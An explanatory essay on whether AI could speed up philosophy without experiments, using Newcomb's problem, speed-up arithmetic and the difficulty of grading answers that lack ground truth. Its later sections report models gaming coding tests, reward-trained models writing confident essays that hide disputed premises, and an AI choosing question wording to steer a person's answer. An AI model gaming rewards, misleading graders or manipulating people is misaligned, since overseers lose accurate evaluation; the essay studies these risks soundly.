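# Whether AI can speed up philosophical and conceptual progress without empirical feedback

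## The question and its terms

Some questions cannot be answered by experiment. Philosophers work on them by proposing principles, testing them on imagined cases, drawing out their consequences and looking for contradictions. AI systems can produce many arguments quickly, and some researchers now ask whether these systems could make progress on such questions much faster than people have. The answer depends partly on what counts as progress and partly on how anyone would find out that an AI had made a mistake.

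Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, is a useful example. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

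| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the forecast has already been made, so the million is either there or it isn't, and either way the agent who takes both gets $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one option beats the other in every possible state of the world.

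The case for taking one box rests on expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is measured in dollars. Taking one box has an expected utility of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both has an expected utility of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

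Two-boxers object that this sum uses the wrong probabilities, because the agent's choice is evidence about the forecast but doesn't influence it. Let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the box. One box is then worth $1,000,000 × *q* and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever *q* is. Both camps accept the arithmetic but disagree about which sum should guide a rational person. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's report that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which answer it was.

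No experiment would help settle Newcomb's problem. If someone built a good predictor and ran the game ten thousand times, one-boxers would win more money than two-boxers, as both sides already expect. One-boxers treat this as their main argument. Causal decision theorists, who hold that a choice should depend on what an act brings about, reply that the problem is an unusual case in which irrational people get the prize, and that each one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes.

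### A priori and conceptual questions

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog uses Newcomb's problem to make the same point and describes philosophy as a mostly a priori domain. A belief has a priori justification when reasoning or reflection supports it without relying on observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "all crows are birds", which anyone who understands it is justified in believing, with "all crows are black", which somebody has to check by looking at crows. People need experience to learn what a crow is, but that experience only gives them the concept.

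A priori justification is fallible. Kant may have had good a priori grounds for thinking that every event has a cause, but many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random. Reflection can also lead to errors that don't depend on physics. It seems obvious that ten thousand beans piled in a cone make a heap, and that removing one bean from a heap leaves a heap. But if both claims are true, removing the beans one at a time would eventually leave a heap of zero beans, so at least one claim must be rejected. An AI that reasons without experiments would therefore gain no special certainty, and it would have one fewer way to discover its errors.

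"A priori" describes how a belief is supported, not whether anyone can check the answer, so a second term, "conceptual", is useful. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define it in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a project meant to help language models reason better about conceptual questions. They call a question conceptual when it has roughly two properties. First, nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer (an independently known correct answer), and there is no widely accepted method for settling the question. Second, people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

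The nature of free will is a clear case of a conceptual question. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is among the hardest open problems in mathematics, but it is clearly not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. The theory of voting includes both kinds of question. Which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question, but mathematicians can determine by proof whether a particular list of properties contains a contradiction. Newcomb's problem is also mixed, because anyone can calculate what each principle of choice recommends, but which principle to follow is a conceptual question.

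The second property excludes hopeless questions from the definition. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone who defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. A critic may object that the theory breaks down when amounts of good are infinite. If the defender has restricted the claim to finite cases, the objection loses nearly all its force. A utilitarian and an anti-utilitarian can agree on that, which is a kind of progress even though they still disagree about utilitarianism.

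### Three ways to lack feedback

"Without empirical feedback" can mean at least three things, and a claim about AI may be plausible under one but far-fetched under another.

On the weakest reading, "without empirical feedback" means that no physical experiment bears on the answer. This is true of both pure mathematics and Newcomb's problem. The hope that AI can speed up progress rests on this reading, since a reasoner doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or a telescope to be built.

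A stronger reading is that there is no ground truth on which to train an AI. On this reading, philosophy differs from mathematics. Developers can give a model math problems with known answers and reward the correct ones, or have a proof assistant (software that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof) accept or reject its work. Even though nobody yet knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, other mathematicians could check a proposed proof. Cooper and colleagues note that the rapid recent progress of reasoning models came on tasks with this sort of verifiable feedback, such as coding and mathematics. Nobody can score a model on whether utilitarianism is true. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a similar difference in human inquiry. He argues that proofs and experiments can compel agreement because they start from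 premises that nearly everyone accepts, whereas an opponent can usually deny some premise of a philosophical argument without giving up much.

The strongest reading removes human judgement as well. Philosophers already judge each other's work, as when referees reject papers and colleagues find flaws in arguments, and a developer could pay philosophers to mark an AI's essays. Whether to keep people in that role is a choice about how to build and use the AI, which the subject matter doesn't determine. Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" that gradually removes people. Human philosophers grade a first generation of AIs until some of them surpass the graders, then those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The scheme assumes that judges can recognise better philosophy than they could write, which is often true of people, and that this remains true at every stage.

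Of the three kinds of feedback, mathematics lacks only experiments. Philosophy lacks both experiments and ground truth, and it would also lack human judgment if AIs evaluated each other's work without people involved. AI success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that a machine can reason at length without experiments, but much weaker evidence about how well it can reason without ground truth.

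### What would count as progress

Progress on a conceptual question could mean that people hold more true answers. It could mean convergence, which is growing agreement among competent inquirers. Or it could mean better understanding, in the form of new distinctions, new objections, and a fuller account of the available positions and their drawbacks.

Chalmers measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth", and finds that philosophy has had much less of it on the big questions than the hard sciences have had on theirs. The measure requires truth as well as agreement because philosophers could agree on an error, and a theist will regard the profession's drift towards atheism as a step backwards. It requires agreement because one philosopher could find the truth without convincing anyone else. Herman Cappelen, a more optimistic philosopher, thinks one discoverer is enough. *Thinking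 about Progress*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, reports his comparison of philosophers to people searching a haystack for a golden coin, who have found it once any one of them has. Chalmers grants that one person can know an answer while others disagree, but he denies that an evenly divided community knows it collectively. This seems right for most purposes. If one AI among a hundred had solved Newcomb's problem, and neither its makers nor the other ninety-nine could tell which one, the solution would be of little use.

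Dellsén, Firing and colleagues, in *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, define philosophical progress in terms of understanding. On their account, a person understands something better when they represent more accurately or more completely what it depends on, what depends on it, and what has no bearing on it. Philosophy progresses when it puts people in a position to understand more, most often because a theory, an argument or a distinction becomes publicly available. This explains why a good counterexample is worth having even when it settles no large question, since it shows that two things which seemed to go together do not always do so.

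The choice of measure can decide the dispute in advance. Dellsén and colleagues suspect that optimists pick whichever achievements philosophers already have, and that pessimists pick a benchmark philosophers are sure to miss. They are wary of counting every new thought experiment as progress, since thought experiments are easy to produce, and the worry grows when a language model can write them in large numbers. They also reject equilibrism, Helen Beebee's view that philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views are coherent and survive examination, with no further question of which set is right. An AI could make a lot of progress by that standard without any ground truth. But a coherent set of views can be entirely false, and most philosophers in a 2020 survey said that their discipline aims at truth, knowledge or understanding.

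Work on Newcomb's problem has made progress by one measure and hardly any by another. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way of computing expected utility that favours taking both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978 and distinguished causal decision theory from evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state of the world. That distinction has organised the debate since. Philosophers found the same structure in more ordinary situations, such as when one medical condition causes both a tempting behaviour and a disease. They also learned to separate two questions that the original puzzle combines, whether it is rational to make oneself the sort of person who takes one box and whether it is rational to take one box when the moment comes. A causal decision theorist can say yes to the first and no to the second. Later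 theorists added a third family, the logical decision theories. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that on these theories an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its own decision algorithm.

Readers today can understand Newcomb's problem far better than Nozick's first readers could, but this has not led to agreement. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 31% favoured taking two boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other response. If either camp is right, some people have had the true answer since 1969, but nobody has been able to show the others which answer it is.

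### Faster work and better work

"Much faster progress" can refer to two kinds of improvement. An AI might do work of the quality that philosophers already produce, but sooner and in far greater volume. Or it might do better work than any person can, raising objections nobody would have found and making more reliable judgements than the best living philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog argues that because philosophy is a priori, there is reason to expect whatever progress AIs make to be quick, but that this does not show they will be good at philosophy.

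Producing more philosophy at its present quality would probably improve understanding more than agreement. A thousand competent decision theorists working through a decade of replies in a month would clarify many of the available positions and arguments. But *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that the output of professional philosophy has grown over the long term without convergence on the big questions. The comparison is loose, because that growth was slow beside what AI could produce and much of the effort went into narrow papers with few readers. It still counts against the idea that philosophy mainly suffers from a shortage of papers. A moderate gain in quality might not be enough to produce agreement either. Bentham's Bulldog imagines future models that formulate objections better than the best human philosophers, and still expects them to be very far from converging on the hardest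 questions.

The available evidence bears on different parts of the question. The history of philosophy can show what argument alone has achieved on each of the three measures at human speed and ability, though a better reasoner might do better. AI results in mathematics and formal logic can show whether machines sustain long chains of a priori reasoning when something reliable catches their mistakes. Controlled tests on philosophical material can show how closely an AI's assessment of an argument matches that of experts, so they are informative up to roughly the experts' own level and hard to interpret above it. Philosophers' current use of AI can show whether it saves them time or gives them ideas they would otherwise have missed, which is evidence about speed and understanding long before it is evidence about truth.

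## The argument that thinking without experiments can be sped up

If AI systems come to do most of the thinking in research, scientists will still have to wait for drug trials to finish and for suppliers to deliver equipment. Philosophers seldom wait for either. Bentham's Bulldog infers that much philosophical progress should go faster than progress in narrowly empirical fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the same of fields that researchers can advance by a priori reasoning or simulation. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

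1. AI will make the thinking that goes into research abundant and cheap.
2. Once thinking is abundant, the pace of research depends mostly on things that thinking cannot replace, such as experiments and equipment.
3. Philosophy needs few of those things.
4. So AI should speed up philosophy more than it speeds up experimental science.

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the first premise with trends they estimated in March 2025. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let developers increase the number of AI researchers they run 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades. But their evidence that AI is approaching human ability comes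 from science questions, programming and machine-learning tasks, so counting the new AIs as extra philosophers assumes that they can also do philosophy.

On the second premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would slow research, though less than one might expect. With so much thinking available, scientists could design far better experiments, get more out of old data, and in some fields use simulations instead. If that is right, experimental science would speed up a lot too, and philosophy's advantage over it would be smaller.

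The third premise holds well for Newcomb's problem and much of ethics, but less well for philosophy of mind that relies on neuroscience or for metaphysical theories of time that have to fit physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse list mathematics, computer science and computational biology among the fields that would speed up most, but don't mention philosophy. Elsewhere they include decision theory, ethics and anthropic reasoning (the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist) among the subjects that nobody yet fully understands. They think AI could bring conceptual breakthroughs, though they consider these even harder to predict than new technologies.

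Producing ten times as many new theories would not guarantee ten times as many true ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. Their examples include Gödel's incompleteness theorems, population ethics and logical positivism. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or observation could test it. Bentham's Bulldog cites this doctrine as something philosophers now plausibly know to be false. In the compressed decade, philosophers would have taken it up and dropped it within a few years. That could still be progress, since they would have learned why the doctrine fails.

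### What a small bottleneck costs

A simple formula shows how much philosophy could gain from having no experiments to wait for. Suppose a project takes one unit of time today. Let *e* be the share of that time which AI cannot shorten, and let AI do everything else *s* times faster. The fixed part still takes *e* and the rest takes (1 − *e*)/*s*, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*)

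If AI can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast those nine-tenths get. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same reasoning, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue against the idea that AI systems will rapidly make themselves vastly more intelligent.

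| Share of the work AI can't speed up (*e*) | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |

The shares of time in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. If AI did the thinking a hundred times faster, a science that spends half its time on experiments would only double its pace. A field that spends 5% of its time on them would go about 17 times faster, and a field that needs no experiments would go 100 times faster. But if just 1% of that last field's work stayed at its old pace, the speed-up would fall to about 50.

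Even without experiments to wait for, philosophy may have other slow parts. Suppose that people insist on checking the AI's work, that this checking takes 20% of the time a project takes now, and that AI does the rest 100 times faster. A five-year project would then take a year of checking plus about two weeks of thinking, an overall speed-up of about 4.8. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than two weeks. Speeding up the checking would help far more. Halving the time it takes, perhaps by having an AI lay out the argument more clearly, would raise the overall speed-up to about 9.3.

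How much human time belongs in *e* depends on the measure of progress. If progress means growing agreement or shared understanding, people have to read the new arguments, discuss them and change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human thought and learning are hard to speed up, and they compare a tenfold technological acceleration to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On Cappelen's view, philosophy succeeds once a single inquirer has found the truth, so almost none of this human time would count. A developer could also remove people from the process and let AIs judge each other, which would restore the factor of 100 but leave open how anyone could check the answers.

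### Diminishing returns

The formula takes *s* as given, but a hundred times as much research labour does not normally produce results a hundred times as fast. One reason is that people working on the same problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows with the square root of labour. A hundred times the labour then gives ten times the progress, which moves philosophy from the table's column for 100 to its column for 10. With 20% of the work reserved for human checking, the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.6.

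A second reason is that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, an effect economists call "fishing out". One common way to write both effects in a single equation is

*g* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *g* is the rate at which the stock of ideas grows, *A* is the size of that stock, *L* is research labour and *c* is a constant. Duplication makes λ less than 1, and fishing out makes β greater than 0. If λ is one half and β is 1, labour has to quadruple every time the stock of ideas doubles, just to keep the growth rate where it was.

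MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of this kind for technology. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over a decade, rather than tenfold, to produce a century of technological progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI reaches parity with human researchers, producing a little over 300 years' worth of progress. So if the supply of AI labour grows as they expect, diminishing returns greatly reduce the gain but don't eliminate it.

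The evidence for fishing out comes from fields in which people can count results. Thorstad reviews some of it, including work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so they needed far more people and money to keep doing it.

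Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would run into the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them. He makes one exception for keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, which human researchers struggle to do and AI does much better. But once somebody has made the easiest discoveries in a field, the remaining ones are harder for both humans and AI.

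Thorstad is writing about AI self-improvement, and it isn't clear that the same pattern holds in philosophy. Philosophy has no unit of output as easy to count as approved drugs. Its productivity may not have fallen at all if we count papers, and if we look at agreement on the big questions, it has been so low that it could hardly have fallen much. Newcomb's problem fits the fishing picture fairly well, since Gibbard and Harper had developed the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory within nine years of Nozick's paper, and much later work refines the positions they laid out. But philosophers also open up new subjects. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list for the last hundred years includes population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist, and a subject that young may have many easy discoveries left.

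Thorstad himself allows that research productivity can stay constant or even rise early on, and that its later decline does little to threaten research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. Declining productivity is therefore a weak objection to the idea that AI could do a few decades of philosophy in a few years, but a much stronger one to the expectation that AI would keep up that pace for the equivalent of centuries.

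Philosophers may have found the right answers to some big questions long ago but been unable to show that they're right. This possibility is more awkward for both sides, because extra labour would then do little to increase agreement, and the lack of agreement would have nothing to do with ideas running out.

### Many thinkers or one long chain of thought

A hundred times the labour could mean a hundred AI philosophers working in parallel, or one AI thinking for a hundred times as long. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers can use extra computing power either way. They imagine an AI concentrating on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes in a row.

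Working in parallel is well suited to search. One good counterexample is enough to refute a general principle, no matter who finds it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them will find the counterexample about 63% of the time. Copies of the same model aren't independent, however, so a hundred copies are less useful than a hundred philosophers from different traditions. The copies have the same training, so if one would never notice a certain flaw, the other ninety-nine probably wouldn't either.

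Building a theory is different because later steps depend on earlier ones, so they have to be done in order. One long chain of reasoning avoids the duplicated effort behind the square-root assumption, but errors accumulate along it. If each step is right 99% of the time, an argument with 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. An AI can recheck its steps, which helps as long as it can recognise its own mistakes. Mathematicians can use a proof assistant to check theirs. Researchers can run controlled tests of whether longer reasoning improves philosophical judgement.

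More thinkers are also a poor substitute for a better one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed the game together and voted on each move, with suggestions from four expert players. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education. Their comparison suggests that an AI with slightly better judgement could contribute more to philosophy than a huge number of average ones.

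### Tools that help people do philosophy

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros (2023) argue that AI could speed up philosophy even if AIs don't do philosophy by themselves. They begin by imagining that every book, article and notebook has vanished overnight. Philosophy would be much worse off, because writing frees philosophers from relying on memory and lets them respond to people they have never met. They think AI tools could help philosophy about as much as writing has.

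Six kinds of AI tool have been proposed for philosophy. The two simplest would recommend relevant literature and objections, and summarise what others have written. A "systematizing" tool would record how philosophical claims bear on each other, for instance that a view about language supports a view in metaethics. A simulation tool would answer as a Platonist or Philippa Foot might, giving the user a capable opponent. Of the last two, one would translate ordinary arguments into formal logic and the other would draw out their consequences. Given the premises that a physical duplicate of a person could lack consciousness and that this possibility would refute eliminative materialism, the reasoning tool would infer that eliminative materialism is false. With thousands of such premises, it could identify which sets are consistent and where an argument uses the same word in two senses.

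They argue that philosophers with these tools would be much better at finding relevant literature, rival positions and errors in their own reasoning, and at coming up with new ideas, questions and arguments. This would make them more likely to reach true views, or at least to get closer to them. Since philosophy makes progress when either happens, they conclude that it would probably make considerably more progress with the tools than without them.

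The most questionable step in the argument is from better work to truer views. Clay and Ontiveros define their terms in a way that makes this step easier to accept. For them, an error is largely something that leads to falsehood, and a justifying argument nearly always makes its conclusion more likely to be true. If the tools find errors and good justifications in that sense, it is hard to deny that they would lead to truer views. But a tool might also give each philosopher cleverer defences of whatever they already believed. Utilitarians and their opponents would then both write better papers, and neither side would be any more likely to give up a false view. A weaker form of the argument would still hold, because Clay and Ontiveros count intermediate stages as progress. These include better objections and a clearer view of the alternatives, even if nobody ends up with more true beliefs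 about the big questions.

The tools would speed up philosophy only moderately while philosophers remained in charge. Suppose a philosopher spends 60% of her time on searching, reading and formalising, and the tools do this a hundred times faster. By the formula above, her work as a whole goes about two and a half times faster. Clay and Ontiveros also expect people to check the output. If a tool reports that one claim supports another, a philosopher has to judge whether it does. The larger benefit is probably in quality, when a tool finds an objection in an unfamiliar literature that the philosopher would otherwise have missed.

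In 2023 they thought there was a good chance that the recommending, summarising and systematising tools would arrive within a decade. They considered the formalising and reasoning tools more speculative, but thought there was a good chance of those arriving by 2100. David Strohmaier's *AI for Philosophy* (2026) argues that the systems AI companies already have can formalise published theories in large numbers and use other software to look for counterexamples.

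### Searching across the whole of philosophy

Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that philosophy in particular should benefit from AI working at scale because of its "widespread inferential dependence across areas". To answer a question in metaphysics, a philosopher may need to take a view on the meaning of words, on what people can know, and on physics. In the history of Newcomb's problem, for example, Stalnaker proposed computing expected utility using the probabilities of conditional statements, a subject that belongs as much to the philosophy of language as to decision theory.

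Few people know more than two or three areas well, so connections and conflicts between distant debates can go unnoticed. A thousand philosophical claims make about half a million pairs, and no department could check them all for contradictions. Some conflicts appear only among three claims, any two of which are consistent, and a thousand claims make about 166 million triples. An AI that could compare claims accurately and with little computation could check far more of these combinations than people can.

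By the same arithmetic, checking triples takes more than 300 times as much work as checking pairs, and checking groups of four takes about 250 times as much again, so a search of this size needs some idea of where to look. Finding a contradiction also doesn't settle which claim to give up, as in the puzzle about the heap of beans. That choice is harder because areas depend on one another, so an unsettled dispute about meaning or causation can leave several others unsettled too.

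Strohmaier concedes that there are no well-documented cases yet of an AI solving a philosophical problem. He also agrees with sceptics that AI papers are often badly written and tend to dwell on minor technical points. He thinks neither matters much for search, which requires only enough ingenuity to try many formal versions of a theory and test them against possible counterexamples. He sees the best prospects in decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where theories are precise enough for software to test. In other areas he expects AI to map the available positions and work out which could bring principles and judgements into a stable balance.

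His boldest claim is that results improve with more run-time compute, the computation that a trained model uses to answer a question. He argues that there are always more counterexamples to consider and more ways to combine people's judgements. This shows that more compute would produce more material, but the results improve only if a person or program can also pick out the good material. Software can often confirm that a proposed case breaks an axiom of a precise theory of rational choice. In ethics, however, whether a case counts against a principle usually depends on an intuition about the case, and a longer search can easily turn up more cases on which people's intuitions differ.

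Researchers could test the claim by giving the same system the same philosophical questions with different amounts of compute, and asking experts to judge the answers without knowing how much compute produced each one. They would also want to know how quickly quality rises with compute. Thorstad reports a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, performance rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. If philosophy followed the same pattern and ten times the compute improved an essay by one grade, a hundred times the compute would improve it by two. That would still fit Strohmaier's claim, but philosophers with a fixed budget would soon find better uses for their money. How bad a linear gain is depends on the scale, however. In chess, an extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against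 a given opponent by about ten.

### From fast thinking to good thinking

Bentham's Bulldog separately argues that AIs should eventually become better than people at philosophy. Evolution selected people for reproduction and gave them philosophical ability only as a by-product, whereas AI developers can train directly for something close to philosophical competence. But to do that, developers need a way to tell when a system has become more competent, and experiments can't provide one.

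Therefore, even if the no-experiments argument is right that one bottleneck is absent, the quality of the thinking remains an open question. An AI that reasoned flawlessly from a mistaken principle of rational choice might draw out consequences in a year that would have taken human philosophers a century. By the formula above, this would be a hundredfold speed-up, even though the principle was mistaken.

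## The problem of checking answers when no ground truth exists

Reasoning models improved rapidly at coding and mathematics through a training method that requires a score for each of a huge number of attempts. Essays on Newcomb's problem have no answer key, so developers have to get those scores another way.

### How a checkable reward trains a model

The method is reinforcement learning. A model tries something, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a simple version goes like this:

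1. The model writes several attempts at the problem, say eight. They differ because the software picks each word partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
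4. The training software adjusts the model so that the words in attempts with positive scores become more likely, and the words in the others less likely.
5. The model moves on to another problem, and the cycle runs again many thousands of times.

For code, the program in step 2 runs a set of tests, and for formal proofs it can be a proof assistant. Either way, nobody has to explain how to solve the problem. If rechecking a calculation leads to more right answers, the model will learn to do it more often. The procedure also doesn't need a teacher who is better at mathematics than the model, because the checking program only compares answers. The model can therefore keep improving after it becomes better than the people who train it.

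Rewards sometimes fail even when answers can be checked. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that models already cheat on coding tasks, for instance by getting round the tests instead of writing a working program. Developers call this reward hacking. But someone who relies on the program will usually find that it doesn't work, and the developers can then write better tests.

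### When people do the grading

With a philosophical essay, the program in step 2 has nothing to compare the answer with. Developers usually substitute human approval. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Since people can't read millions of essays, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. It gives each answer a score *r*, commonly fitted so that

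probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. The score then replaces the 1 or 0, and training continues as before.

The formula does not include people's reasons for preferring an answer. Suppose a model can write two versions of an essay whose main argument rests on a disputed premise. Graders approve of a candid version, with the dispute acknowledged, 50% of the time, but approval rises to 70% for a confident version with the premise hidden, because they seldom notice it. Training will favour the confident version, even if nobody meant to reward misleading essays. The developers would see approval rise and might well conclude that the model was getting better at philosophy.

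Careful graders would make fewer mistakes, but choosing the essay with the highest grade still favors essays that were graded too high. Suppose a grade is the essay's real quality plus the grader's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the best-graded essay in a large batch scores 10 points above average, its expected quality is only 5 points above average. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, its expected quality is only 2 points above average.

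### Dai on what nobody understands about philosophy

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) gives a deeper reason to expect trouble. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long written about AI safety and decision theory. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what makes it succeed. Dai thinks people understand these questions far less well than they understand what makes mathematics or science succeed.

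Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. It may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is very slow. In mathematics, a proof can end a debate, sometimes after a round or two of finding and repairing gaps. In philosophy, there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical kind of computer that can keep revising its output. The computer eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the current output is final.

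If human philosophy works like that, there are two routes to an AI that does it too. The explainer *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes both, using Dai's names for them. In the white-box route, people work out what makes philosophy succeed, turn it into a formal method and program an AI to follow it. In the black-box route, an AI learns from examples of human philosophy, and nobody understands how it works internally.

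Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities to show what the black-box route might miss: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both through experience. One could train a model only to evaluate arguments and then search for those it rates highest, which is roughly what training on a reward model does. Dai allows that this might work. But published philosophy gives a machine few examples from which to learn how people come up with new ideas, and it doesn't record how years of argument change the way a philosopher thinks. An AI could therefore match philosophers on every existing debate and still end up with different conclusions from theirs. Without understanding how philosophers reason, nobody would know whether the AI's imitation was good enough.

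The white-box method avoids that difficulty only if somebody can recognise the correct theory of philosophy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai asks for a solution so convincing that everyone eventually agrees with it. This test is worrying because an AI trained on approval might be very good at producing convincing theories. People could inspect a white-box method step by step, which is an advantage, but they would have to decide by argument whether those were the right steps.

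In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands to explain why AI philosophy might fall behind AI science. Image generators at the time could produce impressive landscapes but often drew hands with six fingers. Clear pictures of hands made up a small part of the training data, and high-quality philosophy is scarce too. But developers can photograph more hands, they know how hands are put together, and anyone can spot a bad one, none of which is true of philosophy. In a 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether this lag is inevitable.

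AI-generated hands have improved a lot since 2024, as Dai later acknowledged, and we would expect that for a problem with quick feedback. The analogy doesn't show how far philosophy will lag. Dai is unsure whether good philosophical examples exist but are hard to collect, or whether people don't know what "good" means clearly enough to pick them out. If they are just hard to collect, money and expert graders could do much to solve the problem.

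One commenter asked Dai why philosophy deserves special attention, since an AI could also propose economic policies that look good but are actually bad. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, which is a point about the stakes. Bad economic policies are also easier to detect, because they eventually affect prices or unemployment, whereas a mistaken theory of rational choice may never show up in any statistic.

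### Carlsmith on ability and disposition

Carlsmith shares much of this worry but is more hopeful about addressing it. His 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, distinguishes fields by how people judge their results. Some AI research aims to improve a single number, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. Physicists and biologists can check their results with experiments, and mathematicians can use proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, people have little to rely on except thinking and arguing. He includes forecasts of the distant future, where the ground truth will come too late to help anyone judge the forecast now.

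He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such research. But to automate work at the level of the best human experts, developers only need to recognise work of that standard, which doesn't require knowing the truth. Philosophers, for example, often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusions.

Judging an AI's argument may be harder than judging the same argument from a colleague. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have made up a story so detailed and consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A philosopher can also usually assume that a colleague was trying to get things right, but can't assume this of an AI that learned by pleasing graders. Researchers could partly make up for this by studying how the AI works internally, or by training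 it on easy questions and testing it on harder ones whose answers they can still check.

Carlsmith also suggests an experiment that would work in philosophy. Researchers would put subtle mistakes into arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an AI assistant helps those people catch them. The planted mistakes would give researchers something close to ground truth in a field that mostly lacks it. But the experiment can only test for kinds of mistakes that somebody already knows how to make.

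In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to actually do it. By human-like philosophy he means the kind that people would endorse on reflection. An AI might be able to predict exactly what thoughtful people would conclude about a new moral problem, and still write whatever its graders like. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default, so he regards disposition as the main challenge. If he is right, a brilliant essay is good evidence of an AI's capability but poor evidence of how it will reason when nobody can follow the argument.

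His main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI wants to know whether a certain way of influencing someone would be manipulative. It could ask the person, but it may foresee that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no. To choose the wording fairly, it needs an answer to the question it was going to ask, so human approval is no longer an independent check.

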